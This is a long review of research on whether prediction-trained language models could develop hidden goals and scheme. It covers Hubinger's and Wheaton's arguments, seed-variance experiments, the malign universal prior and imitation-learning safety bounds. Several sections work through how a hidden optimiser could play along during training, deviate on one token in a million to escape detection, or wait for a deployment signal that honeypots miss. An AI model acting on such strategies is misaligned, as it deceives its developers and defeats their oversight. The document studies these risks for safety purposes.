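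A model with a proxy goal also has to learn that it is in training before it can scheme. Training on machine-learning papers rewards knowledge of gradient descent, but a model could have that knowledge without applying it to itself. Hubinger suggested that a model might eventually answer questions about machine learning better by examining itself. He expected SGD to produce this self-knowledge at some point, but was unsure when that would happen in a model trained only to predict. The web now contains a lot of text by and about chatbots, which may help a model learn about its own situation. Still, a model can predict that a chatbot will call itself a language model just by knowing what chatbots usually write.

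At the last stage, the model predicts well because prediction serves its proxy goal. Hubinger's explanation starts from a gap between a model's knowledge of its training objective and its behaviour. SGD could close the gap by correcting the proxy, or by connecting the model's behaviour to that knowledge. It could also make the proxy long-term. A model whose goal is to collect coins forever, and which has learned how training works, will do whatever training rewards for now so that it can collect coins later. Its performance improves at once, but its goal is no closer to the one its developers intended. From then on, a goal of collecting coins, stamps or paperclips gives the same score, so the loss doesn't push SGD to change the goal. Only regularisation, a penalty on the weights, might still do so.

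Hubinger's last stage requires a model that predicts noticeably worse than its knowledge allows, because a search with a different goal controls its output. It is hard to see how a large gap between knowledge and prediction would develop in a base model, which is trained to predict the next token. SGD has been adjusting how the network uses its knowledge to make that prediction since the first training step.

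### Jose's banana optimiser

In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Arun Jose gives a deliberately oversimplified example of how an early goal might take hold. The text early in training favours an optimiser whose goal is to output "bananas", or related words, as often as it can. If the optimiser stops being myopic before the text changes, it could immediately recognise deception as a strategy.

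Jose was testing the idea that developers could keep a model safe by requiring it to remain myopic throughout training. A brief lapse would supposedly do no harm, because a model that had only just stopped being myopic would still be far from a scheming optimiser. But the banana optimiser meets the requirement while it cares only about the current word, and a single lapse is then enough to make it dangerous.

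Suppose that in early text "crates of" is followed by "bananas" 90% of the time and by "oranges" otherwise, and that later text reverses these proportions. A forecast of 90% for "bananas" has an average loss of 0.325 nats on the early text and 2.08 nats on the later text.

If the optimiser doesn't understand its situation when the text changes, it keeps favouring bananas. The average gradient on the score for bananas is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. SGD weakens whatever produces the preference until the predicted probability of bananas is close to 10%. A search that existed only to produce bananas either loses its influence or becomes a search for the most likely word.

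If the model has already learned that errors change its weights, and its goal includes bananas appearing after training too, it has a reason to forecast 10%. The average loss is then 0.325 nats again and the average gradient is zero, so training no longer works against the goal. If the text had changed in the same way a little earlier, training would have removed the goal.

However, the optimiser would first have to learn the new proportions. Unless oranges are predictable from the surrounding text, it makes the same high-loss mistakes as any other model. SGD then adjusts every weight that contributed to those mistakes, including the weights that encode the goal if the goal contributed.

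The early part of the story has a bigger problem. A model whose goal was to get as many bananas as possible would not stop at giving the word a 90% probability. If it went up to 99.9%, its average loss on the early text would be 0.692 nats, more than twice that of the accurate forecast. Unrestrained banana-seeking would add no loss only if "bananas" always followed "crates of". In that case, a fixed preference for the word would predict just as well and would be easier to learn than a search.

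Developers also usually shuffle their text, so pre-training has no banana phase at the start. Some recent training runs change the mixture of sources, often near the end, when the model already has most of its knowledge. If a model had a goal that it would act on only after such a change, that goal would need to have barely worsened its predictions on all the earlier text.

### Whether the pieces would come in a dangerous order

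David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argued that a model is unlikely to develop the prerequisites for deceptive alignment in a dangerous order. He listed four: goal-directed behaviour, a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, an understanding of what the training is for, and an understanding that it is in training. His estimate of less than 1% was for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a large scale. He assumed developers would train it first on text and then with human feedback on many tasks.

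For pre-training, he argued that a long-term goal and an understanding of the situation help performance only in combination, so SGD has no reason to start on either. A simple formula can represent this. Let h be how far ahead the model's goal reaches, and s how well the model understands that it is in training. Suppose that they change the loss by

ΔL = c·h − k·h·s

Here c sets how much a longer goal raises the loss by distracting the model from the current token, and k sets how much playing along lowers it. The loss changes with h at the rate c − k·s, and with s at the rate −k·h. If both h and s start at zero, these rates are c and 0, so SGD pushes the goal to stay short and doesn't push the model to learn about its situation.

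The argument is weaker if the understanding develops for some other reason, and predicting machine-learning papers might supply part of it. Once s is greater than c/k, SGD starts to lengthen the goal. Wheaton replied that a slightly longer goal would still be only a distraction, because playing along is worthwhile only if the goal reaches past the end of training, which is far off when pre-training covers a large part of the internet.

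This is a good argument against a goal that grows gradually. It is less convincing against a goal that never had a time limit, since a goal of getting as many bananas as possible need not begin as a wish for bananas in the next minute. The network may also have learned to reason about the distant future to predict people who plan for it. SGD would still have to give such a goal control of the outputs without making the forecasts worse at any step.

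Wheaton's argument about later training relied on the order in which a model learns things. A model that has read much of the internet already has some idea of what following instructions and behaving ethically mean. When further training makes it goal-directed, SGD can direct it toward those ideas without creating a separate goal. The ideas don't have to be perfect. A model that pursues a mistaken notion of ethics, and believes it is the one its developers want, has no reason to hide its mistakes, and training can correct them. The dangerous case is a model that acquires a long-term goal of its own before it understands what its developers want.

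Wheaton's figure of less than 1% reflects his confidence in a series of qualitative arguments, not a calculation. Each argument depends on what SGD can easily learn, which nobody can yet measure for goals. Hubinger reached the same conclusion about pre-training, but only as a guess.

A commenter on *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs* gave a more than 90% chance that training tends to produce weak mesa-optimisation, and a 75% chance that it doesn't tend to produce agents in GPT-like models without fine-tuning. These estimates are compatible because a network might search for characters' moves without having a search of its own that controls every output. The commenter accepted human evolution as a near-proof that optimisation can produce agents, but suspected that optimisation would behave differently under very different conditions. Evolution selected organisms partly by the consequences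 of their actions, whereas in prediction training, a model's forecast doesn't change the text it is predicting. The commenter knew of no strong evidence that training favours goal-directed agents, but their estimate still leaves a 25% chance that it does.

A small nudge during training may also produce an outcome that ordinary runs rarely reach. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post trained a small two-layer network on toy data with a penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps, then removed the penalty. The network settled on a different boundary between the two classes than it did without the penalty, and kept it for at least 5,000 steps. The commenter argued that a nudge worth about 50 bits is enough to produce even an outcome with a natural probability of one in 10¹⁵. Another reader agreed that a deliberate nudge could probably do this, but would not call it path dependence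 if ordinary runs hardly ever ended differently. The second reader's point matters more for accidental scheming, because nobody is choosing the nudge.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known early experiment on language models is by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

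All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of them on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor", so a model that relies only on shared words will wrongly label the second sentence as following from the first. Accuracy on sentences like these ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

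*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. Models that relied on shared words and models that used grammar lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. So in this case SGD could learn different rules from the same data, and further small steps would not easily turn one rule into the other.

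That is roughly the pattern needed for the order of learning to produce a goal-directed model, but both rules are ways of comparing sentences, not goals. The choice between them also arose during fine-tuning, where few of the examples penalised the shortcut. Pre-training text is more varied, so it gives SGD many more chances to correct a shortcut that fails.

### Fifty pre-training runs

van der Wal and colleagues repeated pre-training itself. Including five runs that already existed, they had ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, trained on a 300-billion-token collection. The random seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches.

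By most measures the runs were alike. Performance improved at similar stages, and three measures of how the networks represent grammar and meaning followed nearly the same course at every size, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. The models agreed much less on individual multiple-choice questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, where it stayed. If four answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models chose the same one 62.5% of the time:

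0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625

van der Wal and colleagues suspected that the early peak was an artefact of all the models starting with the same wrong answers. Some of the later disagreement may come from small models guessing between answers they can't tell apart.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in the loss and poor final accuracy. Statistics of their weights began to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores fell, so inspecting models during training might reveal such problems early. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably. Both failed runs also performed poorly, whereas a schemer would perform well.

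How similar two runs look also depends on the measure. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of differently seeded models, because the correlation between their losses can be close to 1 even when their predictions differ. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post guessed that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. *speculation on path dependance in large language models* makes a similarly mixed guess, without experiments.

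Fifty runs can't rule out rare outcomes. If 1% of runs produced a schemer, there would be only a 39% chance of getting at least one in fifty independent runs, and somebody would still have to recognise it. These models are also far too small to test what happens when a model with a goal learns that it is in training.

### What survives a change of text

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) varies the data directly. It compares models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters that spent the first half of training either on English or on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The models that did not start with English ended with substantially higher loss on it. This may be partly because they had trained less on English. The result applies to models whose capacity is small compared with what they have to learn.

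The text a model sees late in training can also affect how it responds to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) starts from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already seen 49 billion tokens. One copy then trained on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text, about 1% more, and another on the same amount of text about safety. After identical instruction tuning, the two matched on standard tests of instruction following, refusals and general ability, but they diverged when both received the same further training. The effect was weaker when the final portion was a smaller share of the training.

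Evidence that early structure survives is less consistent. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces the internal structure related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In OLMo-3 7B, this structure kept changing during pre-training and formed mainly in the third stage. In another model, K2-Horizon, the structure from the middle of training persisted for a while but predicted little about the finished model. In both cases, inspecting the model halfway through training would have been a poor guide to the finished model, at least for this trait.

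*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates how far each example moves a model towards its final weights. Literature has more influence early in training, and science and mathematics have more later. But the measure relies on the final weights of a single run, so it doesn't show that a different order would have led to a different model. A proper test would vary many parts of training at once, which is expensive with language models. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) did this with image classifiers and found that the influence of the starting weights depends on whether the rest of the training procedure preserves it.

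These experiments measure losses, answers or representations, but none tests whether a network has a goal, or whether a goal that formed early would survive until the model understood its situation. Another commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected the path dependence that matters for safety to come mainly from training in which a model's behaviour affects its later data. This happens in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary prediction training.

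### Starting large models from smaller ones

Jose suggested using path dependence to make models safer. Developers could start training a larger model from a smaller model's weights. The larger model might then stay relatively close to the smaller one and be less likely to become a deceptive optimiser. Jose proposed GPT-3 as a reasonable starting point, partly because if it were already deceptive and nobody could tell, the situation would probably be hopeless anyway.

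A developer can enlarge a network without changing its forecasts. If a unit has activation a, and sends its signal to the next unit with weight w, the developer can replace it with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight:

w·a = (w/2)·a + (w/2)·a

Small random changes then let the copies learn different jobs. The larger network begins with the smaller one's abilities, but also with any hidden preferences the smaller one had.

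Jose saw two difficulties. Large models may work best with internal methods that small models don't use, so starting from a small model could limit their performance, and a developer who used this approach might fall behind competitors. Also, if path dependence is low, the larger model will end up the same wherever it starts, so a safe starting point makes no difference.

High path dependence doesn't guarantee success either, since a small model may be harmless only because it knows too little. Suppose it contains a banana optimiser that can't yet look beyond the next token. Enlarging the network preserves the optimiser, and further training could teach it about its situation. Developers would need evidence that the small model aims only at accurate prediction, and its good behaviour so far doesn't provide that.

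In *PolyPythias*, small models' representations of language developed much like those of larger models, which offers some support for studying small models first. But each model started from its own random weights, so the results don't show what a large model would inherit from a smaller one. Jose proposed testing this more directly by starting a large model from a smaller one and comparing it with an existing model of the same size. A developer could also plant a harmless preference in the small model first, then measure how much further training is needed to remove the preference from the large one.

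## How an internal optimiser could distort the predictions

Suppose that an optimiser with its own goal has gained control of a base model's outputs. During training, the loss function scores every forecast the model makes. The optimiser can therefore distort a forecast to serve its goal only by accepting a higher loss or waiting until training ends.

### One token in a million

Let the optimiser predict honestly on all but one token in a million, and on that token choose a forecast that costs 5 nats more than the honest one. Five extra nats mean dividing the probability of the actual token by e⁵, or about 148, for instance from 0.9 to 0.006. The average loss rises by

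5 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats

Developers would have trouble detecting this because losses on single tokens vary a great deal. If their standard deviation is 3 nats, the average over a test set of 100 million tokens is uncertain by 3/√100,000,000 = 0.0003 nats, which is sixty times the effect. The bad forecast doesn't stand out on its own either, because an honest model also has a loss of more than 5 nats whenever a writer picks a word to which it gave a probability below 0.7%.

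Comparing the model with an honest twin on the same text would be far more sensitive, because the ordinary variation would cancel out. Four million tokens would contain about four deviations, and each would be obvious. But a developer who had a twin known to be honest would use it instead of the model, and so wouldn't need the comparison.

SGD may still act on a deviation that is too small to notice in the average loss. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients on single tokens, so a bad prediction adds its own correction to the batch gradient. The upward push on the actual token's score is one minus the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.9 produces a push of 0.1, while a probability of 0.006 produces a push of 0.994, almost the maximum. A run of a trillion tokens would produce about a million of these large pushes. They would add up wherever they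 act on the same weights in the same direction, while much of the random variation from other tokens would cancel.

SGD's corrections could still fail to remove the optimiser's goal. The weights that cause the deviations may also help predict other text, and gradients from that text may preserve them. SGD might also remove the cue that triggers a deviation but leave the underlying goal intact. If an optimiser waits until deployment to deviate, SGD has no deviation to correct. Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* leaves open whether SGD would remove an agent that makes a model's forecasts worse. An optimiser that understood its situation might also try to influence how training changes it.

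The average also treats every token as equally important, so it doesn't show whether the errors fall on the tokens that matter most. The alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that rare errors can be catastrophic if something selects them adversarially instead of leaving them to chance. Suppose one token in ten million decides something important, such as whether an engineer opens a valve. A model that errs at random on one token in a million will get an important token wrong, on average, once in ten trillion tokens. An optimiser with the same error rate could get every important token wrong using only a tenth of its errors.

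### An agent among the hypotheses

For a predictor that follows Bayes' rule, the cost of deviating is easier to calculate. This predictor keeps a list of hypotheses about what produces the text, gives each a weight, and forecasts with the weighted average. After every token, it multiplies each weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the token. Let H be an honest hypothesis, and let A be one containing an agent that predicts well until a moment of its choosing. The odds between them change as follows:

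new odds of H to A = old odds × P_H(token) / P_A(token)

While H and A make the same predictions, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however long A behaves well. If A then deviates and gives the actual token a probability of 0.01 where H gives it 0.9, the odds shift by a factor of 90 towards H. A's loss on that token is ln 90 ≈ 4.5 nats higher than H's, so the shift in log odds equals the difference in predictive loss.

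The correction comes only after the forecast. If A holds 99% of the weight when it deviates, the averaged forecast for the actual token is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.019

instead of 0.9. Afterwards, H has 48% of the weight, and a second deviation would leave A with little more than 1%. This is good protection against an agent that needs to deviate many times, but poor protection against one that needs to do so once.

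*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists a similar philosophical puzzle about emeralds among the problems for theories of induction. One hypothesis is that all emeralds are green. The other is that emeralds found until 2020 are green and later ones are blue. Every green emerald found before 2020 supports both equally, so only their prior weights can separate them. A prior that favours short descriptions seems to help, because the second hypothesis has to include a date. An agent's description need not include one, though, because the agent can work out from its observations when a deviation would be worthwhile.

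### Universes with inhabitants

The best-known argument that such agents could dominate a predictor concerns the universal prior, an idealised starting point for prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. As *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets it out, the prior gives a string of bits x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The predicted probability that bit b comes next is M(xb)/M(x). The weights depend only on length, so a program's running time doesn't count at all.

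*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of how people might use such a predictor. They feed it bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. They can then act on the person's conclusions a year early.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents might control the predictions of the universal prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Some very short programs compute whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. If such a program runs for long enough, intelligent beings might evolve in its universe. They could discover that their physics is simple and conclude that their universe carries weight in the forecasts of anybody who uses the prior. They could work out what somebody's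 sensor will record, and arrange matter so that the part of their universe that the program outputs matches the recording. Their program would then predict the sensor well. When an important decision depended on the next bits, they would output whatever led to the decision they wanted.

This program needs to be about as short as the honest alternatives to have much influence. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu guessed that a universe with agents takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify. The Game of Life takes about 4 bytes in a programming language that suits it, a promising starting pattern perhaps 8, and a rule for reading the output no more than 2. By contrast, Xu thought the observations that single out one important decision would contain at least a million bytes.

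An honest program that computes our universe also has to specify where in it the sensor is. The agents can work this out by reasoning, and can concentrate on the places that matter to them. Xu guessed, without measurements, that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours a given group of agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all other cases, the agents can put a billion to a trillion times as much predictive effort into the ones they care about, which gives them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits in the prior.

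Xu imagined a programming language to illustrate how a short program can work in a roundabout way. In this language, people must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs is to put code from an ordinary language inside quotation marks and call the command that runs it. If the new language had a safety feature that the ordinary one lacked, nearly every short program would bypass that feature.

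### Whether the agents could reach the output

Michael Cohen objected that the agents can't know which part of their universe the program outputs. In the discussion *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he imagined agents who know everything about their universe's program except its 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) possibilities. The output doesn't affect anything in their world, so no experiment could narrow these down, and greater intelligence wouldn't help.

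Christiano replied that the agents don't need to identify the right rule. Most rules output garbage and are irrelevant. The agents could control the output of many of the others at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern or producing collisions of unprecedented energy. The honest program has the same difficulty, because few output rules read off the pixels of one camera on Earth. Christiano thought a rule was much more likely to pick up a signal designed to be easy to read than the camera's pixels.

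Cohen also doubted that the agents would try. Christiano had suggested that they could try with a probability of 1%, which would reduce their program's weight by only 7 bits. Cohen answered that sensible agents don't choose which goals to pursue at random, and that if every step of the story needs a few bits of luck, the agents' intelligence contributes little to the outcome. I think Christiano's comparison with the camera is a good answer to the first objection, but it doesn't settle the second, because nobody has added up the bits on either side.

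Another objection is that the agents have to predict decisions in other universes, which may take an enormous amount of computation that they could use for something else. Xu replied that the total amount of computation is roughly the same however many universes they make predictions about, so they could spread it over many. In the 2024 discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a participant noted that the argument requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the computing power needed to understand it well enough to control it. Somebody answered that such gaps are common, because most problems have both fast and slow algorithms.

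Agents with different aims might also cancel each other out. But Xu thought the simplest universe would often dominate, because a universe's weight falls so quickly as its description gets longer. If a hundred universes had equal weight, each could try to influence the decision 1% of the time instead of competing.

### From the universal prior to a trained network

No real system uses the universal prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives two reasons to doubt its importance: the prior depends on which universal computer defines the programs, and no computer can calculate it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, likewise concludes that no prior is truly universal. Neither point makes a predictor safe and, if anything, the dependence on the computer lets agents choose which version of the prior to target.

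Running time is a more serious obstacle for a language model. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, too few to simulate the history of a universe. This hard limit rules out Christiano's story in its literal form, but not an agent that reasons briefly from things the network already knows. A prior that penalises slow programs is a weaker constraint. The "speed prior" adds a penalty of one bit each time the running time doubles, so a program that runs a trillion times as long as another is penalised by only 40 more bits.

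A reviewer of Xu's post argued that the danger can arise without the universal prior. It requires an AI that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and reasons well enough to estimate which kinds of universe contain simulators. Without running any simulated civilisation in detail, such an AI could conclude that a simulation best explains its observations, and then act as it expects the simulators to want. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar worry about a predictor that thinks its training data come from a simulation.

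A reader replied that people rarely let such abstract arguments override what they see around them, and suggested building an AI that stops when its motives conflict. The reviewer thought such an AI would either stop constantly or, if it tolerated small conflicts, act on the simulation hypothesis, because that hypothesis could seem astronomically more likely. This exchange concerns an AI that acts on its beliefs. In a base model that only outputs forecasts, the hypothesis would matter only where it implied different text.

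### Demski's formulation

Demski tried to state the inner alignment problem without relying on a story about how agents arise:

1. A rich enough space of models contains some harmful mesa-optimisers, even if they are a tiny fraction of it.
2. A powerful search returns only models that score very well, which are also a tiny fraction.
3. Some of the harmful mesa-optimisers score very well.
4. So there is some chance that the search returns one.

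Demski thought other researchers spent too much effort ruling out particular stories, such as the one in which an early proxy goal turns deceptive, because the same result could still come about another way. One person had told him that the problem applies to animals and to networks trained for reward, but not to networks like GPT that are only trained to predict. Demski disagreed, because nobody has a theory of when mesa-optimisers can arise.

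Demski argued that comparing description lengths doesn't rule out a mesa-optimiser, because nobody knows how to prove that one must have the longer description. He added that a short piece of extra code might be enough to make any honest model treacherous, in which case the treacherous model's description would be only slightly longer.

He wasn't convinced that penalising computation would work either. A person uses roughly the same amount of brain power for each word, so a per-output limit high enough for human-level work can't rule out human-level scheming. An optimiser could also spread a long calculation over many outputs.

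Demski's four steps establish very little about how large the danger is, since all of them are consistent with a chance of one in 10³⁰. They are a good reply to the claim that prediction training is certainly safe, but they give no reason to expect that a particular training run will produce an optimiser.

### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

One formal result limits what a hidden agent can do, though for a different kind of learner. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an imitator that tries to choose the actions a demonstrator would choose, in a world that cannot be reset after a mistake.

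The imitator gives a weight to each possible model of the demonstrator and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by weight, and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of themselves and everything ranked above them. With α = 0.1 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, it keeps the first two and drops the third, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of 0.95. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives it:

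P(imitator takes a) = min P_m(a), over the leading models m

If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

In the earlier example, the honest model gives two possible actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent's model gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.01 and 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.89. Although the agent's model strongly favours the second action, the imitator takes it unaided only 10% of the time, as often as the demonstrator would. When asked for help, the demonstrator also chooses it 10% of the time, so its total probability is 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.189. A disagreement can therefore nearly double the chance of a bad action on one step. If this happened on every step, the increases would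 compound, so it matters that disagreements become rare.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of the imitator asking the demonstrator for help falls towards zero. They also proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is an upper limit on how likely it can be with the imitator. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, their post about the result, describes this as a limit on what a mesa-optimiser could accomplish, but warns that getting rid of mesa-optimisers in practice might not be easy.

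They also ran a small simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The simulation included about half a million possible models of her choices, and a client left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching that client's tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked her an average of about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left.

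The proof makes no assumptions about the environment, but it does about the learner. The imitator's list of models, which can be countably infinite, has to include the true model of the demonstrator. The developer has to estimate the true model's starting weight and set α a few orders of magnitude lower, so that the true model stays among the leading models. The demonstrator must also be available indefinitely, because training never formally ends.

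### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over

Training a large network meets almost none of these conditions. SGD produces one set of weights, which Christiano compared to finding the single best hypothesis instead of keeping a weighted list. A developer could train a hundred networks and require them to agree, but running them would take a hundred times as much compute.

The networks might also share the same fault. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe model, ten runs would include at least one safe model 65% of the time. If all the runs succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 10% however many runs there were. Demski thought the second case was closer to the truth, since most of the uncertainty is about whether the training method works at all.

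Even an ideal learner might have to ask too often. Christiano described a worst case in which a different false model makes a conflicting prediction on nearly every decision, and on one decision all the false models predict the same catastrophic action. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so with N models it has to ask about N times. N would be enormous because a faithful model of a person would start with a tiny weight. Cohen thought this case was far-fetched because most false models would make ordinary mistakes and lose their weight early.

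Vanessa Kosoy sketched a less expensive rule for a demonstrator whose behaviour isn't random. Suppose the true model has a starting weight of at least δ, and all harmful models together have at most ε. The learner acts without asking if one answer leads by more than ε, because the harmful models can't be responsible for the whole lead. The number of questions is then roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If δ is one in a million and ε is one in ten thousand, that is a little over 100 questions instead of about a million. But Christiano thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make this rule useless too. The argument about the universal prior suggests that harmful models could greatly outweigh the true one.

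Demski saw the decisive problem as the hidden agent's continued influence over when the system asks for help. A self-driving car, for example, might ask in the middle of swerving to avoid a crash. Questions also affect the world through the people who answer them, and there is no point at which the system is certain to stop needing answers.

For a base model, it is unclear whom to ask, because the "demonstrator" is everybody who wrote the training text, and most of them can't be consulted about the next word of a new document. Hubinger and colleagues add that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people it imitates. They preferred predictors partly because a prompt can describe someone more capable than anyone in the training data, but that hypothetical person can't be consulted either.

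### Characters with aims outside the simulation

Requiring hypotheses to agree also doesn't help if all the accurate ones make the same dangerous prediction. John Wentworth, commenting on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, imagined a Dr Nefarious who wants to manipulate anyone who predicts him. Suppose he resolves to burn down any bank that refuses him a loan. A bank asks its model what he will do if he is refused, and the model correctly predicts arson. The bank therefore gives him the loan, whereas a wrong prediction would have led it to refuse and lose its building.

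Wentworth concluded that this is an outer alignment problem, since it isn't clear what anyone would want the model to answer. Demski thought that a problem could be both inner and outer. Either way, predictive loss doesn't restrain Dr Nefarious, who never makes the model predict badly.

Dr Nefarious is a real person in this example but, as Jose warned, a simulated character can also care about the world outside the simulation. The network may still be a pure predictor, since it only computes what the character would write.

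A user can try to exclude such characters with the prompt, for instance by describing a researcher who thinks arguments about simulations are nonsense. If the character is waiting for a sign that the model is in real use, such as the factors of a very large number, the user could write in the prompt that the character already knows them. But somebody who wrongly believes this may also have poor judgement about other things, and there are too many possible signs to test one by one. Jose doubted that honeypots would expose a character this patient, and thought that having people in the simulated world inspect the character's mind might work better.

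Jose listed separately the case in which the whole model is an optimiser that only behaves like a generative model. This optimiser is present whatever the prompt, like Azazel in Scherlis's last story. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, models simulators mathematically, treating the characters as the agents and the simulator as only selecting tokens. That suits cases where the optimiser is a simulated character, but it assumes that the simulator is not itself an optimiser.

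Suppose a model wrongly portrays a novelist as a schemer. The error raises the loss on her letters, and SGD corrects it without having to change how the model predicts anyone else. If she really is a schemer, the portrait is accurate and there is nothing to correct. An optimiser that controls the whole model, by contrast, has low loss only as long as it keeps predicting honestly.

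## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

An optimiser that predicts honestly throughout training doesn't show up in the loss, but it still has to compute its choices somewhere in the network. Researchers look for such computations in two main ways. They can train a probe, a small separate model, to read some piece of information from the network's activations. They can also change the activations during a run and see whether the output changes. A change in the output is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because a network can carry information it never uses.

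People have used the words "planning" and "mesa-optimisation" for several findings that differ in how long the objective lasts. A network may fit a small model to the text it is processing, reducing an error measured on that text, and start again on the next text. It may also select a rhyme before it writes a line, and that plan ends with the line. A lasting goal is a preference about the world, such as for more paperclips, that stays in the weights and affects the outputs on poems, recipes and tax forms alike. Scherlis's Azazel has such a goal.

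### Gradient descent inside a network

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues showed in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) that training on prediction alone can produce an optimisation procedure. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers from simulated systems, using squared error as the loss. Each sequence followed a different hidden rule, so a network couldn't store the rule in its weights and had to work it out from the items so far.

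Suppose that each number is twice the one before, and that the network has seen 1, 2 and 4. If it forecasts by multiplying the latest number by φ, its error on the numbers so far is

L(φ) = ½(2 − 1φ)² + ½(4 − 2φ)²

Gradient descent from φ = 0, with a step size of 0.1, gives φ = 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The corresponding forecasts for the next number are 4, 6 and 7, which approach the right answer of 8. The network's weights stay the same because φ exists only in the activations.

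An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can carry out the first of these steps. In a simplified version without the softmax, the layer multiplies the current number by each earlier one, uses the result to weight whatever followed that earlier number, and adds everything up:

0.1 × [2 × (1 × 4) + 4 × (2 × 4)] = 4

This is exactly the forecast that one gradient step gives.

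When von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with a single layer of this kind, the layer learned the procedure almost exactly. Standard transformers with three and seven layers improved over a sequence in nearly the same way as three and seven steps of a more refined version of the procedure. The first layer paired each item with the one before it, which gave later layers a set of examples to fit. Probes also predicted the next item more accurately from deeper layers, as one would expect if each layer improved the fit.

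They called the procedure a mesa-optimiser because training produced it and it minimises an error. That error is a prediction error on the current sequence, so a network that uses the procedure is still a predictor. The procedure also involves little search, since the network doesn't generate several options and keep the best. One could equally describe the calculation above as a weighted sum of what followed similar numbers.

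*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the starting values of the training sequences meet a certain condition. This procedure recovers the true distribution only under a stronger condition, so a network can contain an optimiser of this kind and still predict badly. Both results concern artificial sequences. They make it plausible, but don't establish, that language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt.

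### Tracking a hidden process

A good predictor also has to keep track of what it is uncertain about. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One of their examples repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random digit. Somebody who starts watching at an unknown point can hold a belief b, a list of probabilities for the three positions in the pattern, and update it after each token x:

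new b = bT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of bT⁽ˣ⁾)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state.

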